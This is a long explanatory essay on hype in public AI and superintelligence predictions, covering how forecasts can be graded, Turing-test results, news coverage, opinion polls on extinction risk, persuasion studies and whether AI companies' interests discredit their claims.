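# Hype and High Stakes in Public Predictions about Artificial Intelligence and Superintelligence

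## What counts as hype, and what makes a prediction gradable

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are public claims about what machines will be able to do, when, and how that will affect people. Scientists have made them since the 1950s, and company leaders, professional forecasters, journalists and campaigners have since joined in. Some predictions are about a single skill, such as driving a car. The most far-reaching are about machines that match or surpass human minds, and the predicted consequences range from great wealth to human extinction. Many people who hear these predictions suspect that much of what they hear is hype.

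In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. If Legg is right, a student who began a three-year degree that autumn will probably graduate into a world where software can do much of the ordinary mental work that employers pay for. TIME reports that in 2011 Legg already gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

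### The levels of AI

AGI usually means, loosely, AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Legg distinguishes "minimal" from "full" AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence is a level above both, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

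Unlike general intelligence, transformative AI is defined by its effects. It means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) used the same comparison for AI's potential impact. A machine could in principle pass every test of general intelligence years before it changed how most people live.

People who predict "AGI" often have different machines in mind. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of how to grade such forecasts, describes the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on world events). For LEAP, AGI must outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date is 2050. Legg sets the bar at the typical person, so the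 gap of more than twenty years between Legg's forecast and LEAP's is partly a disagreement about the future and partly a difference in what they are forecasting. The AI company Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, by which it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.

### Three meanings of hype

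People use the word "hype" for at least three things. One is a claim that goes beyond its evidence. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. One of Thais's examples is the 2017 claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that self-driving cars were possible "right now". Thais's standard suits claims about existing products but is too strict for forecasts, because it counts theoretical support only where a claim follows provably from statistics or mathematics, and nobody can prove a statement about 2028. By that standard, Legg's predictions and those of Legg's critics are all hype. A fairer test compares the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence, so a prediction that gives an event a 65% chance needs less support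 than one that calls it certain.

A second meaning of hype is promotion that disregards evidence. The claim may be true, but the seller would have made it whatever the evidence showed. Thais attributes some of this to investors' expectation of quick returns, which rewards researchers for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) attributes another part to vocabulary. Words such as "agent" and "reasoning" have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one, so a speaker can excite the public with the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when someone objects. One of its examples is the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. That paper leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning, but its title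 states that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues stress that none of this requires an intention to deceive. Their complaint is strong only if the system lacks what the everyday word implies, which experiments would have to establish.

Hype can also mean a wave of attention, in which news stories, keynote talks and viral posts add to a shared sense of urgency. Such a wave can form around a true claim as easily as a false one.

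For judging predictions, the most useful definition of hype is a claim about a technology that is stronger than the available evidence supports and that serves to raise attention or expectations. Under this definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, waves of attention are a possible effect of hype, and indifference to evidence is a common cause.

This definition distinguishes hype from lying, since someone who spreads hype may be sincere. A liar asserts what they believe to be false, or fakes the evidence. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and wanted to use the result in its marketing.

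Honest error is harder to distinguish from hype, because a failed forecast looks foolish afterwards whatever the reason for it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, helped attract attention to the field, and LaCroix and colleagues describe the term "artificial intelligence" as a label chosen to attract notice and funding. The proposal's forecasts were also badly wrong. Yet Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that at the time it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. If they are right, the Dartmouth scientists sought publicity and were mistaken, but did not go far beyond their evidence.

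A warning can be frightening without being hype, because even a modest chance of disaster may deserve a lot of attention. It becomes hype when the speaker claims more than the evidence and arguments support. Armstrong and colleagues assessed Stephen Omohundro's paper arguing that advanced AI systems will tend to develop certain potentially dangerous drives, and rated it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Critics of AI can also repeat a seller's inflated account while denouncing it, which is called criti-hype.

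### Reckless and right, cautious and wrong

Suppose a founder with no working system and no trend to point to announces that a machine will win a major science prize within two years, and one does. The announcement was still hype, because the definition depends on the evidence available when the founder spoke, not on whether the prediction came true. But if a speaker is repeatedly right, that suggests they had grounds the audience missed.

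An accusation of hype is also a claim about evidence, and it can be as careless as the forecast it criticizes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused Todd of accepting company hype. By October 2026, Todd had concluded that the article's numbers for the end of the year had underestimated progress.

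By contrast, Todd found that the superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. A forecast that is too low is not hype, because it does not raise expectations about the technology, but it is still an error and harmful to anybody who planned by it. Low forecasts tend to sound responsible, and they escape ridicule more easily than they should. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) open their discussion of predictions with the remark "There will never be a bigger plane built," which they credit to a Boeing engineer talking about an aircraft that held ten people.

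### The parts of a gradable prediction

Anyone can grade that remark, because "bigger plane" is clear and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But to resolve most predictions about AI, that is, to settle them as right or wrong, a grader needs an event, a date and a resolution criterion fixed in advance. To score how confident the forecaster was, the grader also needs a probability.

Legg's forecast has all of these, more or less. The event is minimal AGI, the date is the end of 2027 and the probability is 65%. The Decoder describes a test Legg has proposed as the criterion. The system must pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its inner details must fail to find any weak points after months of searching. The test is demanding and fairly concrete, but it leaves some room for argument. Nobody has said who picks the teams, and a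 system that appeared in October 2027 might still be under examination at the deadline.

The predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, end with the line "AGI 2027". Benaich is unusually willing to be graded. According to Lee, the report scores its own predictions every year, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the latest ten, and a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them to count as a hit. But the report doesn't define AGI in this prediction, so in a year an enthusiast and a sceptic could look at the same systems and each claim to have been right. Outsiders sometimes make a vague prediction more precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this with Anthropic's description of "powerful AI", then explains why such AI is unlikely to arrive on schedule.

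How a grader should proceed also depends on the type of prediction. Armstrong and Sotala, who analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled, distinguish four:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give a date for a milestone, such as a computer that passes a certain test by 2029. A grader has only to wait.
- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, for example, mass unemployment will follow. If nobody builds it, the prediction never comes up for grading.
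- Plans are claims that a particular method would work, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Someone has to try.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles, impossibilities or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI requires a fundamentally new theory of knowledge. One success without the new theory would refute it, while no number of failures would quite prove it.

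Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting whatever testable claim a vague or philosophical prediction contains. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referential sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace his argument with the weaker claim that self-reference will cause difficulties in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. They acknowledge that a grader could bias the result by making an opponent's claim strong enough to fail, or a friend's too weak to be proved wrong.

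### How to score a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 65% to each of a hundred events, about 65 of them should happen. Legg's single forecast is not enough to measure his calibration, whether or not it comes true.

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Legg's 65% forecast of minimal AGI before 2028 would score (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 if that happens and 0.65² = 0.42 if it does not. A sceptic who said 10% would score 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful baseline.

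A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and so how much it should change a listener's view. If minimal AGI arrives, that would favour Legg's view over the sceptic's by 0.65 to 0.10, or 6.5 to 1, and a listener who started out evenly split between them should become 87% confident in Legg's. If it does not arrive, that would favour the sceptic by 0.90 to 0.35, or only about 2.6 to 1. Indifferent promotion is uninformative because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If a company would announce that AGI is near with probability 0.90 when it is near and 0.85 when it is not, the ratio is 1.06, and the announcement should hardly change the listener's view.

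People often confuse a forecast's modal date with its median date. The modal date is the single most likely year, and the median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster gives 25% to 2028, 15% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years, the mode is 2028 but the median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. A headline that reports this forecast as "AGI in 2028" gives a date that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Legg's forecast at the end of 2011 was also skewed toward later years, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

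### Turing's forecast of 1950

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest predictions about AI that anyone can still grade. Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, roughly 125 megabytes, to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which after five minutes.

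Turing's prediction has an event, a date and most of a criterion, but no probability. The 70% describes the interrogator's performance, and Turing expresses his own confidence only as "I believe", so the prediction can't be given a Brier score.

The date passed without a success. The best evidence on the event itself comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI system at once, for up to five minutes, and then chose the one that seemed human. The machines included several language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some models also received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted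 young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Across 1,023 games the results, set against Turing's bar, were these:

| Machine | Correct identifications | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 44% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 79% | No |

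Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real human 73% of the time. The result held up in a later version with longer, 15-minute conversations, where interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 in 59% of games.

Jones and Bergen use a stricter bar than Turing's 70%. They count a machine as passing when interrogators do no better than chance, and the models did not reliably meet that standard without the persona. Turing also left open who the "average interrogator" should be, and the choice can change the result. GPT-4.5 without a persona met Turing's bar with the online participants and narrowly missed it with the undergraduates. Even ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close with the online participants, who mistook it for the human in 20 of 73 games. Two more mistakes would have been enough for it to pass. Some interrogators chose it because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

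A grader has to choose which test to count as the first success. In June 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy persuaded 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, which on a generous reading dates the success to that year. The experiment by Jones and Bergen is much better evidence and dates it to 2025. Turing was right that machines would succeed, but he was 14 or 25 years too early, depending on the test. His storage estimate was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and at the usual 16 bits each they take up about 6,500 times the capacity he thought sufficient.

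None of this makes the forecast hype. Turing presented it as a personal belief, and added that conjectures do no harm so long as readers can tell them from proved facts. Another forecast in the same paragraph is much harder to resolve. Turing expected educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but he named no way to measure that change. In 2026, LaCroix and colleagues were still disputing the claim that machines think.

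## How predictions reach the public and what they change there

Most people hear predictions about AI second-hand, in a headline or a short video, after investors, press officers and journalists have each used them for their own purposes. By then, a prediction may already have changed what people pay for, build and fear, and occasionally whether it comes true. Turing thought conjectures were harmless as long as readers could tell them from proved facts, but that may be hard to do from a second-hand account.

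### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente, Nik Brown, Mads Borup and others in the sociology of expectations study how promises about a technology affect what people do before anyone knows whether the promises are true. On their account, a promise first attracts funders and engineers and worries rivals. If enough people act on it, the promise becomes a requirement. Those who said they could build the technology now have to deliver it, and competitors have to show that they are working on it too, because a company without a programme looks backward. People eventually judge the technology against the promise instead of against what existed before, so a real advance can count as a failure.

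Self-driving cars went through all of this. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, claimed that self-driving was almost a solved problem. As Thais recounts, Musk repeatedly had to qualify such claims while investors put large sums into the technology, and by 2022 one critic had concluded that "self-driving cars are going nowhere". By then, driverless taxis had been carrying paying passengers around Phoenix for about two years. That would have astonished most people in 2005, but it fell far short of the predictions they had heard since.

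The same cycle operates for AI as a whole, but with more money involved. Thais puts private investment in AI in 2022 at about $93.5 billion, 18 times the 2013 level. She borrows the term "novelty trap" to describe the position of researchers who depend on this investment. They are under pressure to exaggerate, which also gives them a reason to play down doubts about safety and reliability.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

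A prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on whether people's response to it helps to make it true or false. The fear of a race to superintelligence may be self-fulfilling. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who worried about advanced AI long preferred to work quietly through specialists, partly because public attention might set off such a race. The article argues that in hindsight this was not paranoid, and cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers. Musk publicly recommended the book that year and co-founded OpenAI the next. We can't know what would have happened without the book, but its warning may well have helped to start OpenAI, one of the companies now trying to build superintelligence.

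Predictions about AI can make themselves less likely to come true. When early AI researchers missed their own optimistic forecasts, disappointed funders cut their grants, which delayed the predicted machines further. Warnings can also help prevent what they predict, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and this frightens governments into restraining AI companies. If everyone survives, the estimate may have been too high, the world may have been lucky, or the warning may have prevented the disaster.

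One remedy is to make the forecast conditional. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". With that condition, successful regulation no longer counts against someone who gave a high probability. But if governments do intervene, nobody can ever resolve the forecast.

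### Words with two meanings

Much of a prediction's force comes from its vocabulary. LaCroix and colleagues coined the word "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting", for the double use of terms that have both an everyday and a technical meaning. Some of their examples:

| Word | What the public is likely to hear | What engineers usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A vivid perception of something that is not there | False or invented output from a system that predicts likely text |
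| Alignment | Moral harmony between machines and human values | A good score on a narrow stand-in, such as a model of people's preferences |
| Agent | Someone who deliberates, acts and can bear blame | A program that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until a stopping condition |

Researchers put these words in papers, journalists reasonably treat them as standard terms, and headlines such as "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans" lead readers to picture AI as humanlike. Companies and investors take up the popular version, and researchers who want funding then have a reason to use it again. After a while the word is hard to challenge. LaCroix and colleagues point out that anyone can say without explanation that language models hallucinate, while someone who denies it has to explain at length what they mean.

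The danger with predictions is that the audience may understand a forecast in one sense and the forecaster may later grade it in another. For example, "Machines will reason like scientists by 2028" could be a startling claim about minds or a fairly modest one about test scores.

LaCroix and colleagues, however, argue from examples and did not test what readers take the words to mean. "Hallucination" is an odd example of hype because it names a fault. An agent may be a loop of simple steps and still carry out a long task without help, in which case the everyday sense of "agent" is partly accurate.

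### What the news does with a claim

In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times*, in a report quoted by LaCroix and colleagues, called it the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected would walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and "be conscious of its existence". The forecast had no date, and it appeared in the same sentence as the small result that prompted it. Machines can now walk, talk, see and write, but this took decades and methods far more advanced than the perceptron.

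LaCroix and colleagues compare it with a passage from the same newspaper about sixty years later, which credited the game-playing program AlphaZero with "the finesse of a virtuoso". The later passage describes a machine in human terms just as the 1958 one did, but AlphaZero had already beaten the strongest chess programs, so the writer was embellishing something that had happened.

Later researchers counted patterns in news coverage instead of picking examples. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) summarises a British study of six mainstream outlets, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in 2018. In that coverage, industry led the debate, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. The outlets often presented AI as a solution to problems such as cancer, and journalists rarely questioned this. Research on Canadian coverage suggests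 how this happens. Reporters often quoted experts who supported AI, and those experts tended to frame controversial questions in favour of their own institutions. In another British analysis, headlines alternated between promised solutions and warnings of systemic danger.

Hernandes and Corsi collected 3,560 articles about AI that 13 popular Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. Software sorted the articles into topics by the words they shared, and the researchers then read the ten most typical articles for each topic. About 44% of the articles were about the economy, mostly AI in the workplace, and another 23% were about products. "Company", "Google" and "ChatGPT" were among the most common words. There were 143 articles on Sam Altman's brief dismissal as head of OpenAI and 86 on AI in health care.

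Articles about society made up 26% of the total, slightly more than those about products, so Hernandes and Corsi are a little harsh in concluding that social concerns got limited space. Their more telling finding is that the concerns covered were narrow, mostly deepfakes and elections.

Coverage of catastrophe can mislead by making experts seem preoccupied with it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which researchers often mentioned misuse by people among their own concerns. Their answers gave a very different picture from the headlines about extinction.

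Those headlines multiplied in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that within days a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies put the chance that AI would kill every human within ten years at more than one in ten, and that CBS, the BBC and *The Guardian* carried the estimate. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* rejects the prediction, arguing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence. But Newport had to publish a second set of arguments because the first had been hard to follow amid the "tsunami of media attention".

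### What people say when pollsters ask

The share of Americans who believe such warnings depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost three-quarters of adults were concerned about human survival. An earlier YouGov figure, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, lies between the two.

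| Date | Reported by | Sample | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Oct 2025 | SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
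| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls in this table asked different questions, so they don't show that fear rose, halved and then nearly tripled. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance can truthfully tell one pollster that it is unlikely and another that they are very concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much lower bar than "destroy". The order of questions may matter less. In 2023 YouGov repeated a poll on AI and the end of humanity after critics objected to it. YouGov dropped an earlier question about AI surpassing human intelligence, moved one about a pause in research, and got about the same result.

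The September warnings seem to have reached an audience that was largely worried already. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents a Politico poll from that month as a sign that most Americans accept what AI leaders say about the danger. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk, and also links this to warnings from the industry. But eleven months earlier, a majority had already said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. And when Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March.

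YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the only trend here based on a repeated question. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Unless conservatives heard far fewer warnings, exposure alone can't explain the difference, and politics probably explains part of it.

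The public has little trust in AI or in the people who sell it. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Respondents also worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%), so the extinction scenario in the headlines is not quite what worries most of them. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, from March 2026, found that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

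YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". "Skeptical" is ambiguous, since people who chose it may doubt that AI is safe or doubt that it works. Euronews (2026) reports that in Britain, 28% of the public called AI positive for the country, compared with almost half of students, although 68% of the students worried about job losses.

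### Experiments on persuasion

Surveying the same people before and after they hear a prediction gives a better estimate of its effect on opinion than polling after a burst of warnings. Such polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of other events.

Kestin and Soares twice surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and responses to both surveys could be matched for 89 of them.

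Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The largest average increase, 12 points, was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average increase was 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

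The survey was small and its audience unusual. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, so an audience that started at 50% already largely found the case plausible. There was no control group, and as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The answer options were also coarse, so someone who hesitated between "possible but unlikely" and "roughly a coin flip" could add 20 points to their estimate with a slight change of mind. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, and listeners reported their prior knowledge only after the talk, when those it had persuaded might remember having known less.

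A pilot by Wilson, who campaigns for public outreach on AI risk, produced stronger-looking results from weaker evidence. *Effective AI Outreach* surveyed 100 people who had spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% more support for federal regulation. But participants were reporting their own change right after reading material with an obvious message, and may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run larger, randomised experiments, mainly to test whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms.

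The two smaller studies make it plausible that a short exposure can shift the opinions of people who are new to the argument, at least for an hour. That falls short of changing what they vote or march for.

### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI make up more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction, and they all rank at least two other issues higher. Some of them surely gave a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Others may mean it but see no candidate offering to act on it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

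Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise people, for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. And they engage best with what they can relate to their own experience, and they have never experienced a machine takeover. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds that a story needs someone to rescue, and no one is left after extinction.

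In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Each participant saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling of each set. On average, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

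The method ranks themes against each other, so one had to come last, and a message that loses to one about jobs might still move people who heard it alone. Nobody in the test signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme may not mobilise many people.

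Evidence on whether the warnings have backfired is contradictory. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite polls, including Seismic's, in which such concern held steady at around 60%. The two results can hardly both be right about the same question, and the steadier figure at least draws on more than one pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data are more persuasive. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several famous warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news spread that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

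The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety campaigners now also work with social-media creators, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public. However, polls suggest that many people have heard the warning and agree with it but rank other concerns higher.

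Popular anger about AI has a different target. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* argues that AI has been very unpopular with Americans for some time, while on television and in the big newspapers anyone who went beyond a general caution about rogue AI felt backward. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun describes "AI populists", who see the technology as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres, and a few have turned to violence. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March opposed an AI data centre in their community, with electricity costs and water use among the reasons. This is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, because people get a power bill every month.

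Support for regulation is nonetheless broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans favoured slowing development without stopping it. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public considers low priorities, so these majorities may have little influence until the public gives AI higher priority.

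## Whether a speaker's interest discredits a prediction

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and a common reason for rejecting these leaders' predictions is that they have something to sell. The argument, set out in steps, is:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that AI will be immensely powerful.
2. They would therefore say that it will be, whether or not it were true.
3. So their saying it is no evidence that it is true.
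4. So the public should dismiss it.

People use this argument against warnings as well as promises, since a machine that could kill everyone would have to be powerful.

### What a company gains

The first premise is hard to dispute when the prediction is a promise. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) describes AI as enormously expensive and its business model as still speculative, so the companies depend on investors who believe in its future. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

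Warnings are a harder case. If a tobacco executive admitted that cigarettes kill, people would believe it, because the admission would hurt sales. Those who distrust AI warnings think they help sales, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Serazio's example is that an AI able to wipe out civilisation would also seem able to handle work emails.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists this theory and two others. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and the other is that it invites regulation only a few large companies could satisfy. In The Nerve (2026), the columnist Cory Doctorow argues that the AI giants are really afraid of their competition, and may have found a story that would protect them from China and from each other.

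A frightening warning can also do a company serious harm. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the day after Jacob Coxon's warning in September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Serazio's own research also fits poorly with the idea that fear sells. In more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and products that organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. AI companies seem to leave extinction out of their advertising. Fear could still sell to investors, who may react differently from television viewers.

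### Whether they would say it anyway

The second premise is a much stronger claim than the first, because people can profit from a belief that they hold for other reasons. Alexander's best evidence is that in October 2013 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, in a debate with a 62-page transcript. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

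In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who showed executives how a coalition of AI companies might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. His question suggests that warning of danger was not an obvious way to raise money.

So Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product, though he may still be wrong about it, and a general fear from 2013 does not support a specific date he gave in 2025. Alexander's evidence also suggests a different kind of bias, which does not require dishonesty. People who already expected AI to become immensely powerful were the most likely to start AI companies, so agreement among five founders is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people chosen at random from the field.

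### Ignoring a claim and believing the opposite

Suppose the second premise is true anyway. A listener gives a 30% chance that AGI is near. Then a company announces that it is, and the listener knows that the company would have done so with probability 0.9 in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 30%

The listener's view should not change, so the third premise follows from the second. The fourth does not follow if "dismiss" means concluding that AGI is probably far off. To lower the listener's probability that AGI is near from 30% to 10%, the company would have to be almost four times as likely to announce AGI when it is distant as when it is near. A motive to exaggerate doesn't have that effect, because a company that announces AGI regardless of the truth would also announce it when it is near.

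Few companies are completely indifferent to the truth, since customers eventually find out. If the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it is not, the announcement is 1.5 times as likely when AGI is near, and the listener should move from 30% to 39%. Silence would be stronger evidence, because its probability is only 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is not, so the listener should drop from 30% to about 10%. For the same reason, an AI executive who says that progress has stalled deserves more attention than one who says that it is rapid.

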